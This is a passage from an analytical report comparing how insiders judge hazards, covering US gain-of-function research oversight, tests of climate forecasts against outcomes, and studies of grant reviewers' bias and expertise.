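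There are reasons to keep some of this confidential. CDC officials told GAO that the department should consider security risks and private information before publishing anything, and the virologist Felicia Goodrum says that many of her colleagues fear harassment and attacks if they speak publicly about the subject. But these reasons do not justify withholding everything, and the agencies were already giving other federal officials details of risks and safeguards that they kept from the public. GAO recommended in 2023 that the department publish the committee's composition and explain how it applied its criteria, but the department had done neither by December 2025. In 2026 GAO added that the department should regularly publish the results of its risk reviews.

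### The virologists' defense

Virologists who object to broad rules generally accept the need for safety precautions. Anice Lowen of Emory University and others point out that virologists would often be the first affected if something went wrong. They complain that vague and changing rules can discourage useful research without making anyone safer.

Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens in 2015, two years before the police confiscated her viruses. She says her field now avoids experiments that may matter a great deal to public health. Lowen says funders and peer reviewers can change what they expect even when the written policy stays the same, so a student may spend two or three years on a project and then find it hard to publish. Scientists in other countries may do the same experiments under weaker rules.

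Defenders also argue that critics underrate the benefits. Kawaoka says that his H5N1 work showed why countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine. Racaniello argues that nobody can know in advance which research will prove useful. Lipsitch is skeptical, partly because a finding about one strain can mislead people about another. A mutation that had crippled one flu virus in the laboratory later gave an advantage to a related virus that spread around the world.

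GAO interviewed eight experts, chosen to give a range of views. Seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. Seven agreed that it could be dangerous, while the eighth thought people overstated the risks because they distrusted scientists.

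None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from this research. One of the eight experts believed that Covid-19 had come from it "beyond a reasonable doubt." Even if that expert is wrong, the absence of outbreaks would be only weak evidence that the research is safe, because Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do it.

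The virologists' strongest objection is that the rules are too broad. They know which experiments were delayed or abandoned, and most outsiders do not. Their case against special review for the riskiest work is weaker because it relies on their own confidence in laboratory safety and their careers are at stake.

### From wider review to a ban

In early 2023 the NSABB advised the government to widen the review. P3CO applied to pathogens that were already likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. The board wanted it to cover research on any pathogen if scientists could reasonably expect the result to be that dangerous. It also wanted to end blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. As in December 2011, a board that included many scientists asked for tighter control of science.

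Around the same time, dozens of virologists, with Goodrum as a lead author, published a commentary defending their field. They warned that congressional hearings could feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement" and that restrictive laws could leave the country less able to respond to new viruses.

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that such research does not protect people from pandemics and might cause one.

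NIH suspended funding in June 2025. The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The replacement policy was late, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

The United States Government (2026) issued the policy now in force on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The policy forbids federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. Earlier policies had mostly required extra review.

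Proposals that might fall under the ban must go to a single new review body, which has to make sure they fall outside it. Its members must include experts in law enforcement, national security and ethics as well as biology. The body must publish their names, confirm they have no conflicts of interest and report every year on its recommendations. It should normally answer within 90 days. Federal agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set it up. The 2025 suspensions continue until the body and the agencies' detailed guidance are in place.

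ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard." But Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that it leaves so much uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar fears that the country will be less prepared for new outbreaks.

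Congress has considered going further, but taking reviews away from insiders does not guarantee neutral reviewers. A Senate committee approved a bill in 2024 that would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research, and senators reintroduced it in 2025. Under the 2024 version, the president would appoint the board's members. Three biosafety professionals warned that such a board would be open to political pressure. Bryce Nickels, whose group lobbied for stricter rules, told Undark that he saw the bill as a de facto ban on gain-of-function research, and suggested people for the board.

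### Why so few cases?

Ebright thinks P3CO existed mainly on paper because NIH failed to refer most of the projects it should have. Four referrals in more than seven years do seem very few. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving the dangerous agents and toxins on a government list, but that total is a poor basis for comparison because a team can study a dangerous microbe without making it more dangerous.

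Imperiale's estimate gives a better baseline. He thinks only a handful of American laboratories do gain-of-function research of concern. If five laboratories each applied for a new grant every five years, NIH would receive about one relevant proposal a year, or seven in seven years. Four proposals would then be low but not absurd. If there are twenty such laboratories, NIH should have received about 28 proposals over the same period, and Ebright's charge looks much stronger.

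The definition clearly made a large difference to how many projects came under scrutiny. The number rose and fell with the wording of the rule, even though NIH was the main funder throughout.

| Rule | Work it covered | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful | 18 stopped, at least 7 soon released |
| P3CO, 2018 to July 2025 | Enhancing pathogens already likely to cause a pandemic | 4 referred |
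| 2025 order | A longer list of dangerous changes to any pathogen | 40 suspended |

The comparison is rough because the pause and the 2025 order applied to research already under way, while P3CO mostly dealt with new proposals. Political pressure on NIH was also much greater in 2025. Still, about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

The number of referrals depended on how NIH applied the definition as well as on how narrow it was. The P3CO test turned on what researchers could "reasonably anticipate," and in 2023 GAO urged the department to develop standard terms so that staff would identify proposals consistently. NIH made these judgments about research it wanted to fund, and outsiders had no list of the proposals it decided not to refer. There is also no public count of the researchers who removed the risky part of a proposal to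 avoid review. If many did, referrals were low partly because the system deterred risky work.

Shared outlook is the hardest explanation to test. It doesn't fit the board's advice in 2011 or 2023, or the outcome for the four projects that NIH referred, none of which was funded in its original form. If sympathy for the research did make oversight lenient, it most likely did so at the earlier stage, when NIH staff who knew the grantees decided whether a rule applied. The Wuhan grant is the one documented example, and even there the staff accepted a convenient answer only after asking the right question.

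The narrow definition is therefore the best explanation for most of the low count, but nobody can be sure, mainly because the funder made the referrals. Both the definition and the referrals are partly connected to scientists' outlook. In 2016 the NSABB itself proposed reserving extra oversight for a small subset of gain-of-function research, so scientists who valued the field helped decide how much of it the rules would cover.

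An independent panel could help show why NIH did not refer more proposals by applying the old P3CO definition to a sample of those it never referred. The fault would lie with NIH's judgment if the panel flagged many of them, and with the definition if it flagged few.

The 2026 policy allows something similar under its wider definition. Researchers must first declare whether their work might fall under the ban, and the new review body may check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist or university that gives a false answer can lose federal research money for up to five years, so many will probably report doubtful cases to be safe. The policy still relies on insiders' judgment, because work counts as having the potential for a dangerous result if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect that result "with a non-trivial likelihood."

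## Climate scientists' forecasts checked against outcomes

Climate forecasts are easier to judge than reviewers' refusals of virus experiments, because nobody can go back and run the refused experiments to count the false alarms. Scientists have published climate forecasts with numbers and dates since 1970, and many of those dates have passed. Because these scientists were assessing a hazard, forecasts that were usually too low would suggest leniency, and forecasts that were usually too high would suggest severity.

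Three working groups write the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its effects on people and nature, and Working Group III ways to limit it. The charge of alarmism fits Working Group II much better than Working Group I.

### The alarmism charge

In the IPCC's 2007 report, Working Group II wrote that if warming continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high." In the next sentence, it gave their present area as 500,000 square kilometers, about fifteen times the true figure, and predicted that 100,000 would remain in 2035.

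Yale Climate Connections (2010) compared the paragraph with its possible sources and found that it closely matched a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. The journalist had apparently garbled a paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which described all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. The IPCC's table of retreating glaciers also matched the magazine's, including an arithmetic error. Someone had divided one glacier's retreat by 21 years instead of 121, which made the retreat look almost six times as fast as it was.

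Several people saw problems before publication. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and Working Group I author, says he warned the IPCC in 2006. The Japanese government questioned how probable the glacier loss was. The reviewer David Saltz pointed out that the glaciers could not both disappear and cover 100,000 square kilometers, and the authors conceded the point but did not change the text. They answered eight comments on the section by saying they had revised it, but in five of those cases the final wording was the same.

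The claim stood for nearly three years. When an Indian government report in November 2009 disputed that the glaciers were retreating abnormally, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science." The Canadian geographer Graham Cogley helped trace the error, and in January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates." The statement did not mention the year 2035, but Christopher Field, who by then led Working Group II, confirmed that it referred to that claim, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010). The IPCC's next report projected that the glaciers would shrink by 45 percent by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68 percent with 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*.

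The review comments suggest carelessness rather than motivated reasoning, which would mean the authors didn't check a disastrous claim because they expected disaster. A reviewer had recommended a paper in *Nature* warning that parts of the region could run out of water in the dry season. Citing it would have made the section both more alarming and better supported, but the authors said they couldn't get hold of it. They also agreed to cut a different sentence that Saltz thought sounded alarmist. Working Group I had described the world's glaciers correctly in the same assessment.

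The RCP8.5 scenario affected far more research. It is one of a set of emissions pathways that scientists published in 2011 for use in climate models. The number means that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap an extra 8.5 watts per square meter by 2100. Its designers put it at the high end of the range, but many later studies called it "business as usual," as if it described what would happen without new climate policies.

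Energy researchers were among the first to object. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia argued that such scenarios assumed an implausible return to coal. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made a similar objection in *Nature*, noting that RCP8.5 would need a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. The IPCC accepted in 2021 that emissions that high were unlikely. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario because total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1 percent. Both sides can be right, because most of the extra coal use comes later in the century. Even so, studies that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future overstated the danger, and they kept appearing for years after the objection was well known.

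Some recent climate models also warm too fast. Of the models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report, a few projected 2.5 to 3°C of warming under scenarios designed to keep it well below 2°C. Climate modelers discovered the problem themselves when they checked the models against the warming of recent decades. Many of the models that predicted the most future warming had also simulated too much in the past. Earlier reports had simply averaged the models, so in 2021 Working Group I instead combined them with observed warming and other evidence, which lowered the top of the range. Researchers who study climate impacts don't always make this correction, and in 2022 Hausfather and several colleagues warned them to stop using the raw average.

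Errors in a scenario and a model multiply when they occur together. In a hypothetical case where a scenario overstates future warming by 30 percent and a model overstates the response by 30 percent, the combined estimate is 69 percent too high (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). Researchers can bring both errors into an impact study by relying on other people's work, without exaggerating anything themselves.

### The leaked emails and the 2010 reviews

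In November 2009 an unknown person released more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which maintained one of the main records of global temperature. In a 1999 email, the unit's Phil Jones mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline." The decline was in temperatures that researchers had estimated from certain tree rings, and those estimates stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Skeptics took the phrase as a confession of fraud.

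A House of Commons committee investigated the affair, and the university set up two further inquiries. A scientific panel led by the geologist Ronald Oxburgh found no deliberate malpractice but was surprised that the unit had not worked more closely with statisticians. A second team, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, had no doubt about the scientists' honesty and rigor but criticized their lack of openness. It also judged one of Jones's graphs misleading because he had joined tree-ring estimates to thermometer readings without explaining it. Russell's team built its own temperature record from public data and got much the same result as the unit.

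Critics called these inquiries too friendly. One member of Russell's team, Geoffrey Boulton, had worked at the university for 18 years. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted the existing temperature records, provided a more persuasive check. He assembled a team to redo the work, partly funded by a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. The team's record closely matched the others, and Muller said publicly that he had changed his mind. This was one of the closest things to a fair test of insiders by an outsider in any of the three fields, but it covered only past temperature measurements, not predictions.

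The United Nations and the IPCC also asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The economist Harold Shapiro chaired the twelve-member review committee, which included Syukuro Manabe, who had built some of the first climate models. The committee took evidence from critics such as the atmospheric scientist John Christy. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) concluded that the IPCC's process had been successful overall but had serious weaknesses.

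The committee's main scientific criticism concerned Working Group II, whose summary for policymakers had drawn complaints for dwelling on the harm from climate change. The summary expressed high confidence in some statements that had little supporting evidence and in others that were too vague to refute. For example, a prediction that crops will suffer in some places would be almost certain to come true but would be of no use to a farmer.

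Reviewers sent 90,000 comments on drafts of the 2007 assessment, or a few thousand for each chapter, and each chapter's authors had the final say over its text. The InterAcademy Council wanted the editors who supervised reviews to identify the most important objections and make sure that authors answered them. It also found no clear criteria for choosing authors and warned IPCC leaders against advocating particular policies. It proposed an executive committee that would include people from outside climate science. The IPCC created an executive committee, a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

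### The case that scientists understate the danger

Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer believe that climate scientists usually err by predicting too little change rather than too much. *Climate change prediction* collects earlier comparisons of IPCC forecasts with outcomes. In its clearest example, the IPCC forecast in 2001 that the sea would rise less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than in any model the IPCC used for its 2007 report. None of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

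The pattern had exceptions. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, had found that the IPCC's 1990 report forecast too much warming and sea level rise, while the temperature forecasts in its next three reports were about right. The IPCC had also stated its conclusions about hurricanes slightly more forcefully than a later panel of ten experts did. Much of the remaining evidence was less independent than it looks, because several comparisons used the same few years of sea level and ice data. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the studies covered only a small part of climate projections.

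To explain the pattern, they looked at two cases and drew on interviews with scientists between 2008 and 2011. The first case was about ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In January 1992 NASA scientists measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a hole like the Antarctic one could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases on the subject until it had "a complete story to tell."

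NASA's warning was a false alarm, so the case supports the least-drama thesis only through its effect on later behavior. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that for many IPCC scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than what the reports contained. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, agreed that the reports played down the more extreme possibilities. He thought attacks on Ben Santer, who led an important chapter of the 1995 report, had made others more careful. A severe ozone hole did open over the Arctic in the winter of 2010–11, after several people had learned to be more careful.

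The other case was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 meters over centuries or longer if it broke up. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, satellite and field measurements showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC chose to leave out any future speeding up of the ice, noted the omission, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. It could instead have used the models and warned about their flaws, added rough estimates from other methods, or presented its total as a probable minimum.

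James Hansen, the NASA climate scientist who told Congress in 1988 that global warming had begun, thought many colleagues expected worse than they said in public. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, describes a lawsuit over car emissions in which he testified that the sea could rise by more than a meter this century. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and Hansen could not do so on the spot, although glaciologists had told him of their deep concern.

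Hansen called the cause "scientific reticence." He attributed it partly to what he named the John Mercer effect, after a researcher who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate. Hansen recalled that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative to their peers, and that those who played down the danger did better at getting grants. He says the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels. He admitted that these were subjective impressions and that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

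Brysse and colleagues go further and blame the values of science. Scientists are supposed to be restrained, objective, skeptical, dispassionate and moderate. A frightening result provokes an emotion that feels out of place, so they ask for more evidence before accepting it. Conventional statistical tests also favor caution, because they guard more strictly against reporting an effect that isn't there than against missing one that is. Political attacks make scientists more cautious too, but Brysse and colleagues don't think these attacks are the whole cause, partly because the IPCC's authors come from all over the world. They also point out that some geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry had a stake in the question.

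In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler at NASA, called the examples "weak tea." He thought they showed a preference for numbers over qualitative judgment and a need for clearer caveats on forecasts that depend on the weather. He also listed scientists who had willingly made dramatic predictions. Some had predicted that the Arctic's summer ice would soon vanish, but they had extended a curve without a physical reason to expect it to continue. Others had predicted global cooling in 2008. Schmidt criticized the sea ice predictions because they were poorly supported, and he had himself helped make a dramatic prediction about Arctic ozone in 2005 that proved skillful.

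Someone signing as "stefan" replied to his post, disagreeing in part. The replier thought that dramatic scientists were the exception, because making bold claims invites ridicule, and that writing by consensus favors whatever most authors can accept.

Schmidt's list shows that reticence is not universal, but nobody had claimed it was. His point about numbers is a stronger objection. Forecasts will come out too low if scientists leave out every process they cannot yet calculate, however alarming or reassuring, and most of those processes would make matters worse, as fast-moving ice and thawing permafrost would. The IPCC author Richard Alley gave roughly this reason for the 2007 decision on ice sheets, saying that he and his fellow authors did not know enough to give an answer.

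Asking scientists privately for their own estimates is one way to separate the two explanations. Benjamin Horton and colleagues did this for sea level in a survey of 90 experts published in 2014. For a high-emissions future, the typical expert gave a likely rise of 0.7 to 1.2 meters by 2100, while the IPCC's 2013 report gave about 0.5 to 1 meter. The experts individually expected somewhat more rise than the IPCC did, possibly because the IPCC required published evidence for its numbers while the survey accepted hunches.

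### Temperature forecasts since 1970

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) provide the most thorough check of temperature forecasts in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with measured temperatures from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Some of the projections came from the same model with different assumptions about emissions.

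Ten of the 17 forecasts were consistent with the warming that occurred. Four projected too much warming and three too little. Two of those seven were scenarios that Hansen had offered in 1988 as a high and a low extreme. Excluding them leaves three forecasts that were too warm and two that were too cool.

A forecast can fail because the modelers misunderstood the climate or because they guessed wrongly about emissions. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Their measure is

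implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that modelers expected forcing to rise by 2 watts and the temperature by 1°C, but forcing rose by only 1.5 watts and the temperature by 0.75°C. Their forecast was a third too warm. Yet the implied response is 1.85°C in both the model and the real world, so they had the physics right.

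By this measure, 14 of the 17 matched. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which he had called perhaps the most plausible of his three, did much better than before. It had overestimated the warming by about 54 percent, and critics have cited it ever since. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did, mainly because of methane and industrial gases called halocarbons. If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting for this reduces the overestimate to about 21 percent (1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

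The corrected figures are a fairer test of the scientists' judgment about the climate, because modelers cannot be expected to foresee treaties and economic growth. The uncorrected figures are better for judging how well the forecasts would have guided policy. A politician who acted on Hansen's middle scenario would have prepared for too much warming, whatever the reason. Most of the old projections also overestimated future carbon dioxide levels, some by 40 parts per million.

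Some successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly canceled. The study also counted a projection as consistent if its difference from observations was within the statistical uncertainty, a test that is easier to pass over short periods. Schmidt co-wrote the study with three others, so insiders were checking their own field. They published their data and code, and the thermometer records they used include the one Muller's team built.

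They found no evidence that the forecasts systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. This goes against the charge of alarmism, but it also doesn't support the least-drama thesis for warming, the variable scientists have studied most.

### The rival reports of 2025

The accusation of alarmism became American policy in 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to rescind its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for its climate rules for vehicles. In July the Department of Energy (2025) published a review by five scientists whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had assembled. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to prevent it could do more harm than good.

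All five were known critics of mainstream climate science or of how others presented it. RealClimate's *The Endangerment of the Endangerment Finding?* (2025) lists them as John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Christy had given evidence to the 2010 review of the IPCC. Some of their complaints were sound, including those about RCP8.5 and models that overestimate warming, though climate scientists had largely accepted both by then. Others were weaker. For instance, climate scientists objected that the five had used limited data on extreme rainfall and misread what the heat of the 1930s Dust Bowl implied about present trends. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* collects more criticisms.

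The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the government, had started their own review in response to the EPA's plan. They paid for it from their endowments and chose Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist, to chair the committee. The committee finished its report, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), in September. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since, and that the evidence for current and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute." E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* notes that many of the committee's conclusions contradict those of the five critics.

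The two panels reviewed much the same evidence within a few months of each other, but they are not a matched comparison. Wright had picked people whose views he already knew, and the academies were defending a scientific consensus that their own members had helped to build. The disagreement mostly shows that whoever picks a panel's members can largely determine its conclusions. Where the two sides disagree about past warming, checking forecasts against outcomes is a better guide than either panel's credentials. Damage to health and the economy is much harder to check in this way, because no one can observe the same country without climate change.

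The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had criticized nuclear regulators in the 1970s, sued over how the Energy Department's group had worked, and won. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency laws, and a judge ordered it to hand over the group's records. On January 30, 2026, the judge ruled that the group was a federal advisory committee and that the department had formed it unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) adds that Wright picked the group's five members shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next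 national climate assessment.

The ruling was about secrecy and procedure, so it did not settle who was right about the climate. The EPA still rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026. It relied mainly on a legal argument about what the Clean Air Act allows it to regulate, so it did not have to win the scientific dispute.

### Different answers for different variables

The direction of error depends on what scientists were forecasting and, in some cases, on when one checks.

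| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 | 10 matched, 4 were too warm, 3 too cool | No clear direction |
| Sea level, IPCC's mid-1990s report: almost 8 cm in 30 years | About 9 cm | Slightly too low |
| Sea level, IPCC's 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Arctic September ice, average model in 2007: down 2.5 percent a decade | Down 7.8 percent a decade, 1953 to 2006 | Far too low |
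| Himalayan glaciers, IPCC's 2007 report: gone by 2035 | Later IPCC projection: about half left in 2100 | Far too high |

Temperatures since 2017 have not changed this assessment much, and if anything they suggest that forecasts were a little low. In 2007 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.2°C a decade over the next two decades. In 2025 a team led by the climate scientist Piers Forster estimated that human activity had warmed the world at a rate of about 0.27°C a decade between 2015 and 2024. The year 2023 was hotter than most scientists expected, and Schmidt wrote at the time that models could not fully explain the heat.

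Sea level forecasts have usually been too low, but by less than the early comparisons suggested. In a 2025 paper, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues at Tulane University compared the IPCC's mid-1990s forecast with 30 years of sea level rise. The forecast total was nearly right, but the IPCC had underestimated the melting of ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, which errors in other parts of the forecast largely offset. Hansen had suspected excessive caution about ice sheets, as had Brysse and colleagues. The IPCC has since raised its projections. In 2021, its likely range for 2100 reached about 1 meter under very high emissions, and it said it could not rule out about 2 meters.

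How accurate forecasts of Arctic sea ice look depends on when they are checked. In 2012, just before Brysse and colleagues published, summer ice fell to a record low, and models seemed to have badly underestimated the loss. That record still stood at the end of 2025. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had declined little since 2005, and that models quite often produce pauses this long while the long-term decline continues. Anyone who corrected for the scientists' supposed caution in 2012 by predicting an ice-free Arctic within a few years, as some did, was wrong. Most models simulated a decline in Antarctic sea ice, but it grew slightly until about 2014 and then fell to record lows.

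The documented mistakes about effects on people and nature mostly exaggerate the danger, as with the glacier date and the use of RCP8.5. But critics searched Working Group II's report for exaggeration, and few people searched it as hard for understatement. No one has scored a large set of its predictions the way Hausfather and colleagues scored temperature predictions, and the vague ones could not be scored.

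The argument about reticence centers on a possible catastrophe in the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose fate will remain uncertain for decades. Hansen gave a numerical illustration in which ice sheets added 1 centimeter to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and the amount doubled every decade, reaching a total of about 5 meters by the end of the century. At that rate, the second decade would have brought 2 centimeters, or 2 millimeters a year, but satellites measured only about 1 millimeter a year in the late 2010s. Hansen had said that he could not prove his doubling time, and one slow decade does not rule out faster losses later.

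## Experiments and field studies of evaluators close to what they judge

Nuclear regulators, virologists and climate scientists differed from outsiders in their training, employers, legal duties, friends and outlook, so their history doesn't show the effect of any one difference alone. Studies of grant reviewers, journal referees, inspectors and auditors can separate these effects better, because many people in those jobs judge many similar cases, with varying closeness to each one. In some of these studies, cases are assigned to evaluators at random.

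None of the studies involves a catastrophic risk. A bad grant decision wastes money, and a lenient nursing home inspection can lead to residents' deaths, but neither can devastate a country. The studies can suggest how evaluators' closeness to what they judge affects their judgment, but not how large the effect would be when the danger is rare and enormous.

### Bias and expertise in the same reviewer

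NIH, which paid for the bird flu experiments, relies on committees of working scientists to choose most of the research it funds. Committee members know their own fields well, but they may also want those fields to prosper. The economist Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured the effects of both. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method.

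Li matched almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them. She counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply comparing applicants who had a close member on the committee with those who didn't would be misleading, because good scientists get more citations.

Li used the makeup of the committees to make a fairer comparison. A typical committee has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups are similarly qualified, but the permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, one applicant might have been cited by two permanent members and another by two temporary ones. An online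 appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that such applicants were of similar quality.

Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Scientists who apply for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the work they propose, and they may publish it even if they get no money. She matched the applications to articles that the same scientists published too soon afterward for the grant to have made a difference, and counted how often other researchers cited those articles.

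A biased committee favors close applicants whether they are good or bad. A committee with expertise can tell good applicants from weak ones, so it gives the good ones a better chance and the weak ones a worse one. In an invented example, a committee funds 30 percent of strong applications and 10 percent of weak ones when no member is close to the applicant. The table shows what it might do when some members are close.

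| Committee | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| No close members | 30% | 10% |
| Close members, bias only | 35% | 15% |
| Close members, expertise only | 35% | 5% |
| Close members, both | 40% | 10% |

In the draft of Li's study, each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a modest improvement in the quality of the application. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives the published estimate as 2.2 percent. But Li also found that committees were better at picking out good work when they had members close to the applicants.

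The benefit of this expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent. But she measured quality by citations, which partly reflect what is fashionable, so a reviewer who backs a popular topic may look more discerning than they are.

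Li's draft also includes a model of when a committee should listen to a biased adviser. The adviser recommends an application if

expected quality > the committee's standard − the adviser's bias.

If the adviser's bias is small, the committee benefits from following the advice, because the adviser knows things it doesn't. Above a certain level of bias, the committee learns nothing useful from the recommendation and funds no applications from the adviser's field. In this model, honest specialists therefore have a reason to worry about their reputation for bias, since a committee that stops trusting them will also ignore their good advice.

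### Harsher judges of familiar work

Closeness had the opposite effect in an experiment at an American medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with the school to run a real competition for research ideas about diseases of the hormone system. It attracted 150 short, single-author proposals. The twelve winners received $2,500 each and had a better chance of sharing $1 million in later grants.

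The evaluators were 142 of the school's own researchers. Roughly a third had published on these diseases, a third had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to the subject. Each scored a random batch of 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The experimenters hid the authors' names, and evaluators worked alone without knowing who the others were.

Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own work about one point lower than the most distant ones, a gap more than a third the size of the typical 2.6-point variation around the average. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the gap can't be explained by specialists systematically receiving worse ones.

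Boudreau and colleagues think specialists simply notice more. A proposal's merits are often plain to any scientist, but its practical problems may be visible only to someone who has tried similar work. If so, extra knowledge mostly reveals flaws, and an overseer from the field might therefore be harsher than an outsider.

Professional rivalry is an unlikely explanation for the low scores, although nobody observed the evaluators' motives directly. Rivals should be especially harsh towards proposals very close to their own work, and most of all towards original ones that could overtake it. Scores instead fell steadily as proposals got closer, and closeness mattered no more for original proposals than for others. Whether the evaluator was junior or senior also made no clear difference.

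This experiment is the clearest evidence that closeness can make evaluators harsher. It does not show that the closer evaluators were too harsh, because nobody knew how good the proposals were, and the more distant evaluators may have been too generous. The "outsiders" were also accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how specialists compare with the public.

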